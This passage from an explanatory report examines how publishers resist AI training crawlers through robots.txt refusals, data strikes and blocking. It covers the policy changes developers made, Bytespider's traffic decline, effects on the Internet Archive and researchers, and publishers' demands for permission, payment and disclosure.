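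Text can also enter the training set through users' conversations with a chatbot, if the company trains on them. A user may paste in an article, or the assistant may fetch a page whose publisher refuses GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti raise this as a possibility, and nobody outside the companies has measured how often it happens.

Synthetic data, or text written by a model, can pass on facts without the original wording. In Graf and colleagues' experiment on poisoned web text, for example, most planted claims survived rewriting by a language model. Even Apertus was trained partly on answers written by other language models. If those models were trained on refused pages, some information from those pages may have reached Apertus indirectly.

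### Data strikes

In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data together to make a company's system worse and force the company to bargain. Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated such strikes with film ratings in *"Data Strikes"* (2019). They removed some users' ratings, retrained a recommender system on the rest and measured how much worse its suggestions became. They concluded that strikes could be effective.

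The result doesn't transfer easily to publishers. A film service can't get a striking user's ratings from anyone else, and it needs new ratings every week. A developer that loses a newspaper can learn most of the same facts from its competitors, and it keeps the old articles. The closest thing to a strike simulation for language models is the run in which Fan and colleagues removed the news publishers as well as the refusing sites. This cut about 12 percent of the text, and the model's general scores did not fall. Nobody has published how much text would have to be removed before they did, and the amount would depend on which publishers joined. A strike by every medical publisher might hurt a model more than a strike by ten times as many blogs.

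*When Search Eats the Web* (2026) uses an economic model in which each publisher decides separately whether to stay open or leave. As AI answers take a growing share of its search visits, each publisher compares what it earns by staying open with what it could earn elsewhere, minus the cost of leaving. Suppose the best publisher would earn 10 from search if AI took no visits, could earn 6 from other sources, and would pay 2 to leave. It stays until AI has taken 60 percent of its visits, when both choices are worth 4. A publisher of half the quality would earn 5 from search or 3 elsewhere. If leaving also costs it 2, it stays until AI has taken 80 percent.

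In this model, nothing happens for a long time, and then the best publishers leave first, which lowers the average quality of what remains. If so, experiments with the refusals of January 2025 may be a poor guide to the effects of a later wave. But the model is theoretical, and it doesn't show how much worse an AI system would become. It also doesn't cover copies that developers already hold.

A data strike would need many site owners to take part, but few opt out unless their web platform does it for them. Lawenda found that 60 to 95 percent of a platform's sites had an opt-out when the platform turned it on by default, compared with at most 2.1 percent when owners had to turn it on themselves. On the Czech and Slovak lists, one dominant platform's default produced about three-quarters of all opt-outs. That platform's customers are online shops, whose product pages AI developers can probably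 do without.

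## What developers changed, and who else was affected

Since 2023, AI developers have published names for their training crawlers, separated search from training and offered ways to refuse training. Publishers wanted these changes, but in those years the companies also faced lawsuits and new regulation, and needed web pages for products such as ChatGPT's search. The table grades how likely it is that publishers' resistance caused each change. "Strong" means that a developer met a specific demand soon after someone threatened it with consequences. "Plausible" means that the pressure came first but the company had another good reason to act, and "weak" means that it would probably have acted anyway.

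| Date | Change | Pressure beforehand | Rival explanation | Link to resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | OpenAI names GPTBot and explains how to refuse it | Artists' lawsuit against other AI companies | European opt-out law | Plausible for lawsuits, weak for blocking |
| September 2023 | Google introduces Google-Extended | Publishers' first refusals of GPTBot | Matching OpenAI | Plausible |
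| May 2024 | OpenAI promises Media Manager, an opt-out tool for creators | Creators' criticism and lawsuits | Preparing a legal defence | Plausible, but OpenAI missed its deadline |
| July 2024 | OpenAI names a separate search crawler | Half of reputable news sites refuse GPTBot | A new search product | Plausible |
| July 2025 | Most large developers sign the EU's code of practice | The AI Act | Legal duty | Weak |
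| December 2025 | OpenAI stops presenting robots.txt as a control on ChatGPT-User | More refusals | Assistants need live pages | None, because this went against publishers' wishes |
| June 2026 | Google tests a switch for leaving AI Overviews | Publishers' complaints to the UK regulator, which prepares a binding rule | Few good ones | Strong, through the regulator |
| September 2026 | Microsoft agrees to read training refusals in robots.txt | Cloudflare's plan to block Bingbot | EU enforcement from August 2026 | Strong, through Cloudflare |
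| October 2026 | Four companies back a shared training opt-out | The same dispute, and IETF talks | A simple rule of their own suits them | Plausible |

In both strong cases, publishers had help from an organisation that could hurt the developer. None of the changes resulted as clearly from publishers' own robots.txt files.

Refusals of GPTBot can't explain why OpenAI named it, because publishers couldn't refuse it by name until OpenAI published the name. But when OpenAI introduced its search crawler, about half of reputable news sites already refused GPTBot. If OpenAI had used GPTBot for search too, ChatGPT's search would have started without those sites. OpenAI needed a search crawler anyway, but the refusals gave it a reason to keep the two separate. By November 2026, according to Mehri and colleagues, Perplexity and Meta also used a separate crawler name for fetching pages that users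 had requested.

### The tool OpenAI promised to creators

In May 2024 OpenAI said that a tool called Media Manager would let creators identify their works and choose whether OpenAI could train on them. Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* that OpenAI planned to release it by 2025. The tool was supposed to recognise text, images, audio and video across many sources, which could have helped illustrators whose portfolios are on someone else's platform.

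PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) reports that OpenAI missed the deadline for its opt-out tool, Media Manager, and had stopped mentioning it. A former employee told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority", according to *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025). Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, expected that most creators would never hear of Media Manager and that OpenAI would still use it to defend training on their work. The opt-outs OpenAI delivered work through robots.txt, so they mainly serve people who control a website.

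### OpenAI's move from training to search

*AI Bot Traffic by Country* (Elbeyoglu, 2026), an analysis of Cloudflare's data, found that OpenAI's search crawler and user-triggered fetcher rose from 23 percent of the company's requests in February 2026 to 51 percent in October. GPTBot's share of all AI-bot requests fell from 12.7 to 5.5 percent. Sites also refused GPTBot more often, answering 4.9 percent of its requests with a 403 (forbidden) in July and 15.4 percent in October.

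The link between this change and publishers' resistance is weak. GPTBot's share had already dropped to 9.7 percent by July, before the refusals tripled. OpenAI's search crawler also grew between July and October, although sites refused it about as often as GPTBot. OpenAI probably crawled more for search because its users wanted current answers.

### Did blocking drive Bytespider away?

When Cloudflare introduced its one-click block in July 2024, ByteDance's Bytespider was the busiest AI crawler on its network and the one that sites blocked most, according to The Decoder. A year later, in a post announcing new blocking tools, Cloudflare reported that Bytespider's traffic had fallen by 71.45 percent since the first week of July 2024. It also said that the share of its protected sites that the crawler reached had fallen from more than 40 percent to 9.37 percent, and that over a million customers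 had switched on the block.

A large part of Bytespider's decline probably came before the block. In a separate analysis, Cloudflare found that Bytespider's requests fell by 85 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, or from 100 to 15 for every 100 it made in May 2024. If traffic was still at that level when Cloudflare measured the 71.45 percent fall, the equivalent figure for the first week of July 2024 was about 53 (15 divided by 0.2855). In that case, Bytespider had already lost nearly half of its May 2024 traffic by the time customers got the button.

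The estimate is rough, because the two counts may cover different customers. Bytespider's share of AI and search crawling also fell, from 22.8 percent in May 2024 to 14.1 percent at the start of Cloudflare's later comparison. That comparison probably began in July 2024, though PPC Land dates the 14.1 percent figure to January 2025.

The option also blocked GPTBot, yet GPTBot's requests rose by 305 percent between May 2024 and May 2025. Applebot's fell by 26 percent, even though the option let Applebot through when Liu and colleagues tested it. For blocking to explain Bytespider's smaller reach, more than three-quarters of the sites it used to visit would have had to block it, but Liu and colleagues found the option switched on at only 5.7 percent of the popular sites they could check.

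ByteDance may have disguised some of its crawling, which Cloudflare's counts by name would have missed. According to PPC Land, requests under Bytespider's name often come from outside the 2,560 addresses that ByteDance publishes. Some of those requests are from impostors. ByteDance also runs crawlers under other names, such as TikTokSpider and Doubaobot, and could have moved work to them. This doesn't prove that ByteDance disguised or moved any crawling, but the public data can't rule it out.

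Bytespider's later figures fit a change in ByteDance's plans better than a retreat in response to blocking. The crawler made 3.3 percent of AI-bot requests in February 2026, 5.3 percent in July and 3.7 percent in October, according to Elbeyoglu. Its share in India fell from 29.4 percent in July to 8.3 percent in October. PPC Land cites analysts who put its worldwide share as high as 10.25 percent in May. Blocking had become more common by then, so a crawler driven away by blocks would have had little reason to return. ByteDance probably finished a large round of collecting in 2024 and has crawled in bursts since.

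Blocks kept Bytespider out of particular sites, and ByteDance may have given up on some of them. But the 71 percent fall is weak evidence that blocking changed the company's conduct. TollBit still found Bytespider in early 2026 on pages whose publishers had refused it access.

### Which developers have most to lose

Large American developers have reputations, business customers and offices where a court can reach them. They publish their crawlers' names, and most say that their training crawlers obey robots.txt. They are much less open about what they do with the pages they collect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosures, one of which is the name of the company's crawler and how to opt out of it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the questions changed. Training data was among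 the topics companies disclosed least about.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. That would also explain their crawling policies. Offering an opt-out requires little of them and protects them from criticism, while disclosing a list of the pages in a training set could help publishers sue.

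Small search companies have more reason to take risks, because they can't answer questions without current pages. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), which tested successively stricter files, found that AI search crawlers' compliance fell from about 90 percent for requests to slow down, to about 35 percent for total bans. New companies also benefit from being unknown. ShapBot, which the company Parallel uses to build a search index, grew from almost none of the AI-bot requests in February 2026 to 4.3 percent in October. Elbeyoglu found that 85 percent of its requests succeeded, compared with 70 percent of GPTBot's, and suggests this is because few firewalls list it yet.

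Chinese developers vary as much as American ones. In Wan and colleagues' index, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored in the same middle group as Google and Anthropic, while two American companies, xAI and Midjourney, came last with 14 points each. ByteDance says that its crawler, Bytespider, obeys robots.txt. Mehri and colleagues report that ByteDance has not documented the crawler, but PPC Land found documentation on the website of ByteDance's Chinese search engine, where few Western site owners would look. A European publisher would find it hard to sue a developer with no business in Europe, but ByteDance, which owns TikTok, does a lot of business there.

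Anonymous scrapers have no reputation to protect, and publishers usually don't know whom to sue. In *The Great Divergence*, a report for Cloudflare, Weiss (2026) puts "undeclared" crawling at 0.44 percent of AI-bot activity. That figure covers bots that Cloudflare recognised but whose operators state no purpose, and it leaves out scrapers that pass as human visitors.

### What developers now accept

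Large developers now generally accept that they should name their training crawlers and let publishers refuse training. The shared opt-out of October 2026 extends this practice, and Microsoft's plan to honour it in robots.txt removes one of the main exceptions.

Developers disagree on whether a publisher's refusal should cover pages that a user asks an assistant to read, and on whether search and training need separate crawlers. The Apertus team accepted that a new refusal should also remove old copies from its training set, but the large companies have not. Many artists reject opt-outs altogether because they want developers to ask permission first.

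### Archives

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, has saved copies of web pages since 1996 and shows them to the public through its Wayback Machine. Some publishers now refuse its crawlers because they fear that AI companies will take articles from the archive. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, found 241 news sites that disallowed at least one of these crawlers in January 2026, and 382 in May, of which 342 were local. One company, USA Today Co., owned about 80 percent of the sites in the January count, so decisions by a few owners can limit the archiving of hundreds of local news sites.

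heise's *Fighting AI training* describes the increase as more than 50 percent in five months. Some of it came from a wider search, because Deck and Tameez added crawler names to their list and checked more files by hand. Some refusals may also have no effect. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) cites a count of 23 major news sites that block "ia_archiverbot", but the Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, told Deck and Tameez that it doesn't use that crawler. The Guardian lets the archive's crawler in but filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface.

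The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* states that AI companies train on archived news without permission, but no publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive says it limits and monitors bulk access, and Graham calls the Wayback Machine "collateral damage" in the conflict between publishers and AI companies.

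The Internet Archive cites two studies that suggest what the public could lose. Pew Research Center found that about a quarter of a sample of web pages from 2013 to 2023 had disappeared, and the archive's own analysis found that it had saved about 15 percent of the vanished pages. That share is small, but the archive may hold the only public copy of a story from a newspaper that has closed. More than 200 journalists signed a petition supporting the archive, including one who relies on archived articles from defunct local papers to cover counties in New York.

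### Researchers, open datasets and volunteer hosts

Common Crawl faces more refusals than any large AI developer. In October 2026 its crawler, CCBot, got the page it requested only 9.7 percent of the time, compared with 72.2 percent for Googlebot, according to Elbeyoglu. Sites answered 51.1 percent of CCBot's requests with a 403 error, up from 39.7 percent in July. Publishers are mainly trying to keep their pages from AI developers, but academics who study the web and teams that build open datasets and models also use Common Crawl's archives. Few of them could run a crawler of that size themselves.

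Some news sites, including Reuters and Time, now refuse any bot they haven't approved, according to *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026). A university that wants to crawl these sites then needs permission from each one. In a June 2026 article in Techdirt's *scraping* collection, Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that researchers and journalists use automated access to find security flaws and investigate discrimination. She accepts that AI bots can slow websites down or take them offline.

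Most of the burden on Wikimedia and the volunteers who host open-source code comes from the crawling itself. PPC Land (2026) describes research by Cloudflare and ETH Zurich on how crawlers interfere with caches. A full cache discards the page that has gone longest without a request. When crawlers request thousands of obscure pages, those pages push out popular ones, so the main server has to do extra work to serve human readers too.

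Crawler traffic can surge. PPC Land mentions a site that received 1.4 million requests from Bytespider in one day, and an analysis of more than 7 billion log entries that found OpenAI's crawling had tripled after the company released GPT-5 in August 2025. Defences also create burdens. Anubis makes human visitors wait, and the Internet Archive has to run filters and monitoring partly to reassure publishers.

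### The advantage of large companies

Google gains most when publishers block AI crawlers but must still allow Googlebot. Weiss reports that, among sites using Cloudflare's crawler controls, nearly seven times as many blocked crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot as blocked Googlebot between July 2025 and January 2026. Googlebot reached about 1.7 times as many pages as ClaudeBot, 1.76 times as many as GPTBot and 167 times as many as PerplexityBot. These page ratios also reflect how much each company chooses to crawl. Cloudflare has long campaigned for Google to split its crawler.

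OpenAI and other established developers have a different advantage. They hold copies of web pages made before publishers began refusing scrapers, and they can pay for new material. Amazon pays the New York Times at least $20 million a year for a licence, and few start-ups could afford that for one newspaper. A university team that wants to obey every refusal can't afford licences and often lacks the older copies.

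ShapBot's success shows that a newcomer can still collect a great deal before sites start to block it. Pay-per-use schemes could also help small companies by letting them buy only what they need. But if more publishers follow Reuters and Time in admitting only approved crawlers, new companies will have to negotiate before they have much money or many users to offer.

### What publishers have asked for

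Publishers' public demands concern permission, payment, control and credit.

| Who | What they asked for |
|---|---|
| Alden Global Capital's newspapers, July 2025 | Permission and fair payment from AI companies that train on their work |
| UK publishers, including the Guardian and the Daily Mail's owner, early 2026 | Separate Google crawlers for search and AI |
| News/Media Alliance, April 2026 | That Common Crawl honour 20 publishers' opt-outs and remove their pages |
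| SPUR coalition, 2026 | Control over AI use, and reports on how AI agents use and cite articles |

Sites that complain about server load mainly want slower and less wasteful crawling. None of these groups has made access depend on how a developer tests its models, what safeguards it uses or how fast it builds more capable ones. The reported terms of the licensing deals include no such conditions either, and cover only money, permitted uses and sometimes links back to the source. Most contracts are secret, so a safety clause could exist, but a publisher that had won one would have good reason to announce it.

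Publishers have a commercial reason not to ask developers to build AI differently. The Conversation's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* (2026) observes that publishers want to sell their content to technology companies. A newspaper that required a buyer to delay a model until it passed certain tests would probably have to accept a lower fee, and it has no staff who could judge the results. Artists who refuse all training on their work want something other than money, but they are asking developers only to leave that work out. The organisers of Poison Fountain want to hold AI back, but they have offered developers no terms.

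Of publishers' demands, disclosure is the closest to what AI regulators want. Publishers want a list of the pages a developer trained on so that they can set prices and prove copying. Safety researchers could use the same list to check whether a model's test questions were in its training data.
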